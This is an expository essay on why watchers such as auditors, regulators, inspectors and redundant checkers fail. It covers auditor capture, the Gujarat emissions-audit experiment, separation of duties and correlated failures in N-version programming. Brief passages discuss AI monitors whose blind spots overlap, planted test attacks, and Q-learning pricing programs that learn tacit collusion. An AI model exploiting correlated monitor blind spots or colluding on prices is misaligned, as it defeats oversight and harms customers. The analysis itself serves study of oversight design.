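Watchers can also come to share the outlook of people who don't employ them. Regulators are the usual example. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want by offering politicians votes and money, a kind of bargain Tirole later modelled. The legal scholar James Kwak describes another route, which he calls cultural capture. Regulators deal with the same firms for years and may come to identify with their staff, look up to them or know them socially. A bank examiner may then accept the bank's view of a risky loan without expecting a job or a favour in return.

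Auditors are more likely to side with a client when its problems grow gradually. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein point out that a company's condition usually worsens slowly, so an auditor who has worked with it for a long time may get used to each small imperfection. If a bank's lending gets slightly riskier every year, an examiner who compares each year with the one before will never see much to object to, while a newcomer might be alarmed.

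It is hard to measure how much of this drift comes from contact, because an examiner who agrees with bankers more after ten years may have learned something true about banking. A third experiment by Moore and colleagues paid every adviser a flat fee and varied their contact with clients. Some advisers never met their client, some sat beside the client but only exchanged paperwork, and others spent a few minutes getting to know the client first. All three groups favoured their own side, and a friendlier relationship did not significantly increase the bias. Advisers who never met their client erred in the client's favour by $1.4 million on average, against $3.5 million for the other two groups, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.11). A few minutes of conversation is also a poor test of how years of working together affect judgment.

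### Why penalties work better against bargains

Penalties deter misconduct by influencing a deliberate choice. An accountant who knows that the managers have inflated revenue can weigh the client's goodwill against the expected penalty, *qF*, where *q* is the probability of detection and *F* is the size of the penalty. An accountant who has come to believe that the revenue figure is fair sees no such choice and expects a second check to find nothing. This accountant's estimate of *q* is therefore close to zero, and multiplying *F* by ten hardly changes the expected penalty.

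Penalties also have less effect because a client's displeasure is immediate and comes from someone the auditor knows, while prosecution is unlikely and may be years away. The investors who would suffer from a false report are strangers. Moore and colleagues make this criticism of the longer criminal penalties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron. Bazerman and Lowenstein had already advised the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in their evidence *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, to forget about better training and stronger sanctions and remove the conflicts of interest.

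That probably goes too far. An auditor who is afraid of a lawsuit may collect more evidence before forming an opinion, and a firm with a lot to lose can have a second partner review difficult audits. Reynolds and Francis found that offices were stricter with prominent clients, which suggests that fear does influence auditors' decisions. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their experiments faced punishment for fraud, but they doubt that the pressures towards leniency and caution would happen to cancel out and leave an unbiased judgement.

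In the accident experiments, the bias did fall substantially when participants read the case papers before learning which side they were on, a change that involved no rewards or penalties. Almost all the pairs then quickly agreed on damages. Auditors can't easily work in that order, because they know who hired them before they examine the books.

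## Rules on who hires, pays and checks the auditor

Lawmakers can at least change who hires the auditor. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took that choice away from the managers of American listed companies and gave it to the audit committee, a group of directors who hold no management post and may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee also sets the auditor's fee and settles disagreements between the auditor and the managers. A finance director who dislikes an auditor's view of a doubtful asset can no longer dismiss the firm, but can still complain to the directors. But Enron already had an audit committee when it collapsed. Companies still pay their auditors under the Act, and directors may want a clean report almost as much as managers do.

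The Act also barred auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. A textbook on Pressbooks lists the main ones, such as bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and acting as internal auditor. These bans removed much of the consulting income that managers could use to reward leniency. They also reduced the risk that auditors would have to judge their colleagues' work, as Andersen's auditors did.

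The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* sets out the detailed 2003 rules. The audit committee must approve any non-audit service in advance, and the company must disclose to investors what it pays its auditor for audit and non-audit work. An audit partner may not earn extra pay for selling the client other services. These rules reduce the auditor's financial stake in keeping a client but don't remove it. Even without any consulting work, Andersen would have had its audit fees from Enron to protect, which were nearly as large as its consulting fees.

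The one-year cooling-off period restricts job offers to auditors. A firm may not audit a company if certain of the company's managers were on the firm's audit team within the year before the audit began, so a company that hires its auditor's senior staff too soon has to find another auditor. Managers can still promise an auditor a job in 14 months' time, but the auditor has to trust them to keep the promise after doing the favour. In the no-bribe condition, the delay lowers *k*, the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor.

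Some independence rules covered ties that were probably harmless. When the SEC relaxed the rules in 2020, one of its examples was an audit partner in Atlanta who was still repaying student loans she took out before her career began.

### Changing the partner or the firm

The SEC's rules also require partner rotation, because cooling-off periods and service bans don't stop an auditor from growing used to a client. The partners most involved in an audit must leave it after five years in a row and certain others after seven, with an exemption for some small firms. A new partner hasn't spent years accepting the client's explanations and may question them. But the new partner works for the same firm, which has the same fees to protect, and exposing an old mistake would embarrass a colleague.

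The evidence on partner rotation is mixed. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used the American audit regulator's data to follow partners through their terms. They found no evidence that audit quality declined as partners stayed longer, and little sign that it improved when a new one took over. Five-year terms may be too short for quality to decline, or the available measures may be too crude to detect it.

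*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) measures audit quality more directly, using the corrections that Chinese auditors made to their clients' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look, and also in the departing partner's last year. Partners apparently take more care when they know a successor will soon read their files, so rotation may work partly as a second check.

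Since 2016, the European Union has gone further by requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change the whole audit firm at least every ten years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit jointly. The EU also bans auditors from providing many non-audit services to these clients and caps fees for the rest at 70 percent of the average audit fee.

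Firm rotation reduces what an auditor can lose by annoying a client. Suppose a client would normally stay with its auditor for another 20 years. Losing that client costs the auditor 20 years of fees. Under a strict ten-year limit, a firm in its sixth year has only four more years of fees to lose, and a firm in its tenth has none. A competitor will also take over the audit soon and may find problems that the first firm let pass.

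The drawback of forcing companies to change audit firms is that the new firm knows the company less well. Italy has required such changes since 1975, after nine years at most. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change than later in the auditor's term. New auditors worked more hours than usual at first, yet charged less. This is fairly strong evidence against frequent changes, although researchers have to estimate earnings quality indirectly.

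The United States has never required companies to rotate their audit firms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of such a rule around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The audit regulator reconsidered the idea in 2011 but dropped it after the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid it.

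### Inspecting the auditors

That regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the Act created under the SEC's supervision. It registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and punishes violations. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte's review of Andersen came out about a month after Enron's bankruptcy and found Andersen's quality controls sound. Firms that review each other have a reason to be lenient, as in Laffont and Meleu's model of agents who agree not to report each other. The firms can't retaliate against a public inspector in the same way, because it does no audits for them to criticise.

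Some governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Researchers could therefore compare foreign companies that were listed in the United States and followed the same American rules, but differed in whether the PCAOB could inspect their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in companies' internal controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate earnings less. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in other ways, so inspection might not explain the whole gap.

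*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors, probably because investors trusted the figures more.

The published inspection reports seem to have had less effect. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no sign that companies used the reports to choose between audit firms. One reason may be that the PCAOB keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The reports also don't automatically reach the people who hire auditors. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* describes a complaint about having to request them and a proposal to require firms to give them to audit committees every year. If inspection improves audits,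 it is probably more because auditors fear the inspectors than because they fear losing clients.

That fear depends on auditors not knowing which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, another of the Big Four, obtained confidential lists of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left it for KPMG, and KPMG's staff used the lists to improve the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. KPMG had hired people away from the body that inspects it, and the cooling-off rule is meant to stop companies from doing the same with their auditors.

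The share of bad audits found in PCAOB inspections also can't be projected onto other audits, because the PCAOB does not pick audits at random. In a 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, acknowledged that inspectors infer how well a firm's quality controls work from a limited, non-statistical sample of audits, with little direct testing of the controls themselves.

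### The PCAOB in 2026

Logothetis wants inspectors to examine audit firms' quality controls first and use individual audits to confirm what they find. He argues that "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements." At Andersen, one of his examples, some staff knew the right accounting answer, but the firm had no reliable way to make that answer prevail. He also wants to make it harder for firms to predict which audits inspectors will choose.

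However, the details leave more to the firms. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), inspectors would use each firm's internal assessments to find its riskiest clients, which Logothetis said could lead to more inspections. A firm may leave a problem out of those assessments because it missed the problem or wants to hide it. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June the PCAOB also proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Together, the changes would make inspectors rely more on firms' controls while removing a required outside check on those controls at the largest firms.

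The PCAOB's own independence has also become less secure. The SEC removed four of its five board members, cut its budget by nearly 10 percent and reduced the chair's pay by 52 percent, according to *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, by the law firm Parker Poe. The firm expects milder inspection results and fewer enforcement actions. The new chair, Logothetis, took office in February. *Logothetis 'Deeply Honored' to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB* (Bramwell, 2026) describes him as a 40-year veteran of Ernst & Young, one of the firms he now oversees. Someone with that background knows where auditors skip work they should do, but may also share their outlook. Congress seems to have had this trade-off in mind in 2002, when it required exactly two of the five members to be certified accountants.

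Later changes at the PCAOB point in different directions, and it is too early to tell whether audits will suffer. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close the office that represented investors. In November, the PCAOB created five specialist enforcement units, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). It also approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent when Umesh (2026) wrote *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

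The SEC has proposed requiring fewer companies to have auditors check their internal financial controls. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, many companies have needed an auditor's opinion on these controls as well as on their accounts. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that the proposal would exempt companies with less than $2 billion of publicly traded shares, up from $700 million. This would exempt about 1,700 more companies. Newly listed companies would be exempt for five years, even if they were worth more than $1 trillion.

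### The Gujarat experiment

Under all these reforms, the audited company still paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when the company doesn't pay. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit of their emissions. The plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the water and air, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

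This system already had strict safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, a much tighter limit than the EU's. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. If the regulator found a firm's reports inaccurate, it could withdraw the firm's certificate and void its reports for other plants.

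None of this had kept the auditors honest. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lowest prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review. The penalty of decertification, *F*, was therefore large, but the chance of it being imposed, *q*, was close to zero. Rotation didn't help either, because a plant that had to change its auditor could choose another lenient one, and an audit firm known for leniency would find new clients more easily.

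The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant | A central pool |
| **Fee per audit** | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
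| **Back-checks** | None | Unannounced, for 20 percent of readings |
| **Pay for accuracy** | None | From the second year |

In a back-check, staff from an engineering college measured the same pollutants again at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges never audited the plants in the experiment. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would check. If readings are selected independently and a check always exposes a false one, an auditor who invents one reading has an 80 percent chance of going undetected, and an auditor who invents ten has about an 11 percent chance.

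In the first year, the researchers stated no penalty for a bad back-check result. In the second, they ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000. An auditor who fell from the top half to the bottom quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit, nearly three-quarters of what plants paid for an entire audit under the old rules. But the ranking used each auditor's average accuracy, so a single false reading might not have reduced the auditor's pay.

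### What the experiment found

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old rules to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. They didn't warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, the auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Auditors had apparently been inventing figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

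Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Readings just under the limit were still more common in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks, which indicates that some auditors still altered their figures.

Better auditors signing up for the better-paid work doesn't seem to explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. The firm had the same training and equipment at both kinds of plant, but who chose and paid it was different.

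About six months after the last audit, an independent survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1 percent of readings. They argue against capping because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

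The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants probably cut pollution most because they had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. If the regulator had ignored violations altogether, more accurate audits might not have reduced pollution at all.

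### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant under the new rules received all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also argue that some of the changes would have had little effect alone. Auditors could have taken a higher fee and kept inventing figures if nobody checked their work. Back-checks would have been a weak deterrent if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. Random assignment without a fixed fee might have left auditors with too little money to take the measurements.

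There is some evidence about the effects of the individual rules. When auditors under the new rules began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution levels they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported under the old rules. The bonus may explain this rise, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible for it at once, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. Back-checks may also have improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently faced one at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other such plants, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

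Duflo and colleagues also present the trial as a test of whether better incentives can overcome the unconscious bias that Bazerman and colleagues described. It is a weak test, because an auditor who reports a measurement that nobody took almost certainly knows the report is false. The results are much better evidence that a principal can break up bargains between auditors and the firms they audit.

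Financial audits would also be harder to back-check. A second technician can measure the smoke from the same boiler, but two honest accountants may disagree about what an unusual asset is worth, so a difference between their valuations doesn't prove that either lied. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that random assignments in finance might have to last longer than a year, because an accountant needs time to learn a company's books.

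Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. Those figures cover only two years. The researchers warn that over a longer period, the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

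## Separation of duties and the assumption of independent failure

The engineering colleges in Gujarat caught false readings by repeating the auditors' work. Most organisations can't afford to do everything twice, so they divide a job among several people, which accountants call separation of duties. Anyone who cheats then leaves a mismatch in somebody else's records.

Separation of duties usually means keeping four tasks apart: authorising a transaction, recording it, holding the money or goods, and checking the records against what is there. Suppose one employee does all four for a small company. The employee can invent a supplier, approve its invoice, pay the money into a private bank account and record the payment as stationery. At the end of the month, the same employee compares the ledger with the bank statement and truthfully reports that the two match.

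When a company assigns payments, bookkeeping and bank reconciliation to different employees, the one who makes payments can still send money to the wrong account. But the colleague who compares the ledger with the bank statement will find a payment that nobody recorded. The bookkeeper can falsify the ledger but has no access to the money. A manager who approves a false invoice is harder to catch, because the payment matches both the ledger and the statement. Many companies therefore pay only after the warehouse has confirmed that the goods arrived.

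### Two keys for one lock

Computer scientists adopted a similar rule, "separation of privilege," in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it among eight design principles. The two argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the command.

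In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, brought the bookkeepers' version of separation of duties into computing. Military security rules mostly governed who could read a document, whereas a business worries more about who can change its accounts. In Clark and Wilson's integrity model, users can change important data only through approved programs, and someone must first certify that each program leaves valid data valid. For instance, a program that records a payment must reduce the cash balance and the supplier's unpaid bill by the same amount.

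The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and whoever draws up the list must make sure it separates duties. A person who certifies a program may not run it, because they could otherwise approve a program with a hidden flaw and then exploit the flaw. The programs also record every change in an append-only log. Other procedures check that the data are still valid, for example by comparing stock records with a warehouse count.

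*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes separation of duties as control AC-5. It requires organisations to identify the duties that need separating, document them and set access rights to match. NIST says that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. An administrator who did both could give themselves access to the payroll system, raise their own salary and delete the log entry. Violations can also span several systems, as when someone can add suppliers in one system and approve payments in another.

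### A fraud that needs a partner

According to NIST, separating duties helps reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". Separation can't stop two people who agree to cheat. If the employee who makes payments shares the money with the one who reconciles the accounts, the company is no safer than if one person did both jobs. KPMG defeated this kind of separation when it obtained inspection lists from people at the PCAOB. Clark and Wilson accepted this limit and noted that auditors routinely certify a system on the assumption that nobody has colluded.

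But a fraud is riskier when it needs a partner, because the employee has to reveal the plan to a colleague before gaining anything from it. Suppose each colleague has a 30 percent chance of reporting such an approach. An employee who needs one accomplice then has a 70 percent chance of recruiting without being reported, while one who needs three has only about a 34 percent chance. The employee must also pay the accomplices under an agreement that no court will enforce, which is the side contract in Tirole's model, and any of them could later confess or demand more.

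Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who carries out each operation, to make collusion less useful. If ten clerks can do the reconciling and a computer randomly picks one each month, a thief with one accomplice among them is safe in only one month out of ten on average.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects figures on frauds that its members have investigated inside organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Frauds with more perpetrators cost their victims more:

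| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| **Two** | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| **Three or more** | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

ACFE thinks losses are higher when people collude partly because together they can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but large thefts may need more people, and investigators may look harder for accomplices when more money is missing. Rank could also explain some of the difference. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with about $50,000 for ordinary employees, and executives can pressure subordinates to help.

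Almost half of the known frauds had at least two perpetrators, which suggests that partners aren't very hard to find. The partners were fellow employees in 48 percent of cases, suppliers in 29 percent and customers in 11 percent. Median losses were higher with outside partners ($240,000 with suppliers and $372,000 with customers) than with fellow employees ($200,000). Dividing duties among a company's own staff gives little protection if a purchasing manager takes kickbacks from a supplier.

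Would-be fraudsters still have good reason to fear their colleagues. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Some fraudsters also seem to understand the danger of letting anyone else do their job. Frauds by people who refused to take holidays or share their duties were among the longest-lasting, and typically went undetected for 18 months or more, compared with 12 months for frauds in general.

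### When two checkers make the same mistake

Saltzer and Schroeder meant their two keys to protect against accidents as well as betrayals. The keys protect less well against accidents if the holders' errors are correlated, and the risk of being reported does nothing to prevent such errors.

Suppose two checkers examine the same work and a warning from either is enough to stop it. A fault then gets through only if both miss it. Let *p* be the probability that each checker misses a fault. If their misses are independent, meaning that one checker's miss makes the other's no more or less likely, both miss with probability *p*². If their misses have correlation *r*, both miss with probability

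*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

This follows from the definition of correlation. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, so that each checker's score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation *r* is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds *p*², divided by that variance. For two checkers who each miss 10 percent of faults, the formula gives:

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
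|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1% | 10% |
| **0.1** | 1.9% | 19% |
| **0.5** | 5.5% | 55% |
| **1** | 10% | 100% |

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses nearly doubles that share. At a correlation of 0.5, each checker would have to miss only about 2 percent of faults for the pair to do as well as the independent pair. At a correlation of 1, both checkers miss the same faults, so the second adds nothing.

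The better the checkers are, the more misleading the assumption of independence becomes. If two checkers each miss 1 percent of faults, both will miss the same fault in about 1 of 10,000 cases if their failures are independent, but in about 50 of 10,000 if their failures have a correlation of 0.5.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if they share no teacher or office, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose 90 percent of faults are easy and each checker misses 5 percent of these, while the other 10 percent are hard and each checker misses 55 percent of those. Each checker then misses 10 percent of all faults. Even if their misses are independent on any particular fault, both miss 3.25 percent of all faults, which gives a correlation of 0.25. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a general version of this argument in 1985. Shared training or sources can raise the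 correlation further.

The correlation can also be negative if each checker catches what the other tends to miss. When each misses 10 percent of faults, *r* can fall as low as about −0.11, at which point no fault gets past both. A principal choosing a second checker should therefore consider which faults it catches as well as how many.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped to make software safer by combining programs that fail independently. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Some supporters argued that each version could then be less reliable, or less tested, than a program used alone. The Airbus A310 already used a related method, in which two programs controlled its wing flaps and slats and the system disconnected if they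 disagreed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that people write independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, by checking conditions such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

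Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests. They counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

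The shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their early analysis all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits common to students at one university don't explain the result. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed 936, including all of those 323. Two independent programs with these failure rates would probably never have failed on the same test. The correlation between the Virginia and Irvine programs' failures is about 0.59.

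Four programmers made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can disagree in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge rather than to the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

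About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the careless, one-off mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. If so, checkers who have each passed a demanding test may share more of their remaining blind spots than beginners do.

### The critics and the reply

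Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as UCLA practised it, because the task was small, the acceptance test had only 200 cases, and the students had followed no set development method. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of these was identical.

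Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after presenting their first results. They pointed out that their programs had failed an average of 0.07 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have used harder tests. The UCLA experiments, like theirs, had used students. Knight and Leveson's programs went through 200 acceptance tests in addition to the programmers' own testing, and other research had found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made programs fail together.

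The reply noted that the programs in both groups' experiments were tiny by industry standards. Knight and Leveson's specification was only six pages long because it left the choice of method to the programmers. UCLA's was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which gave its programmers less room to differ.

Knight and Leveson's best answer was that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can contain different faults and still fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, some joint failures came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs.

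Joseph also objected that programs giving different wrong answers shouldn't count as failing together, because a majority vote goes wrong only if most of the programs give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority gives no usable answer, which is also a failure. This dispute hardly matters for auditors and monitors, because two checkers who miss the same fault both report finding nothing, which is the same wrong answer.

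*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later NASA project that used 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent. Knight's university took part, so this was not a fully independent confirmation, but the research group also included Kelly, one of the critics. The critics' objection about scale was stronger, because both experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves that their result might not extend to other applications.

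### How much a second checker still adds

Redundancy improved reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed about 40 times. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once. Someone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failures about fortyfold.

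Programs written by AI also fail together more often than independence predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and found joint failures on 429 tests, where independence predicted about 115. Voting in groups of three still cut average failures by two-thirds. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting achieved less than half of the gain that independence would have allowed, and that combining different models helped only partly.

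Engineers can't always test whether two systems fail independently. American aviation rules require failures of critical aircraft systems to be extremely rare, which engineers usually take to mean at most one in a billion hours of operation, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability.

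A principal with two auditors or two AI monitors has a similar difficulty even at ordinary levels of reliability. To estimate the correlation between their misses, the principal needs to know how many faults both missed, but neither reports those. The principal can plant known faults, as AI developers do with synthetic attacks, and count how many get past both checkers, but this measures the correlation only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

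## How pricing algorithms learn high prices without communicating

Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, yet their programs failed together because the students had made similar mistakes. Pricing programs can also coordinate without communicating, but they do so because they compete repeatedly in the same market and each adjusts to what the other does. Economists had explained how repeated competition can keep prices high long before anyone tested the idea on learning programs.

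### Why a seller might not undercut

When the same firms compete repeatedly, they can collude tacitly, because a firm that cuts its price now may provoke its rivals into cutting theirs later (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, 2003).

Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a day when they compete and 15 a day when both charge a high price. A station that undercuts the other's high price earns 20 that day. If the other station competes from then on, the station that undercut gains 5 that day and loses 5 on every later day, compared with keeping its price high.

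Whether that is worth it depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of earning 1 in the next period. A station does at least as well by keeping its price high if

15/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning 15 forever, and the right side is the value of earning 20 once and 10 forever after. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5, which means an interest rate of at most 100 percent per period. Stations that change their prices daily easily meet this condition, because daily interest rates are far below 100 percent.

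More firms make the condition harder to meet, because each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to take from the others. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if *n* firms sell identical products, share the collusive profit equally and earn nothing when they compete, δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four.

Patience makes tacit collusion possible but doesn't by itself cause it. Two patient stations could also compete forever, or settle on any of many prices in between, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory gives little guidance on which of these will happen. Human managers could agree on a high price in an illegal phone call, but it was not obvious that programs could reach one by trial and error.

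### How a Q-learning program sets a price

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used a simulated market to test whether pricing algorithms learn high prices without communicating. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers can also buy neither. If the sellers competed only once, each would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge a little over 1.9. In every period, the sellers simultaneously choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

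Each seller uses a Q-learning program to set its price. The program's input is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each seller chooses from 15 prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, called states. For each state and each price the seller could charge next, the program estimates the total profit, with later profits discounted, from charging that price now and choosing well afterwards. It keeps these estimates in a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

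After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Calvano and colleagues studied most closely the setting where α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose the old estimate was 100, the seller has just earned 6, and the highest estimate in its new state is 110. The amount in brackets is then 110.5, and the new estimate is about 101.6. Q-learning is slow because each update changes only one of the 3,375 cells.

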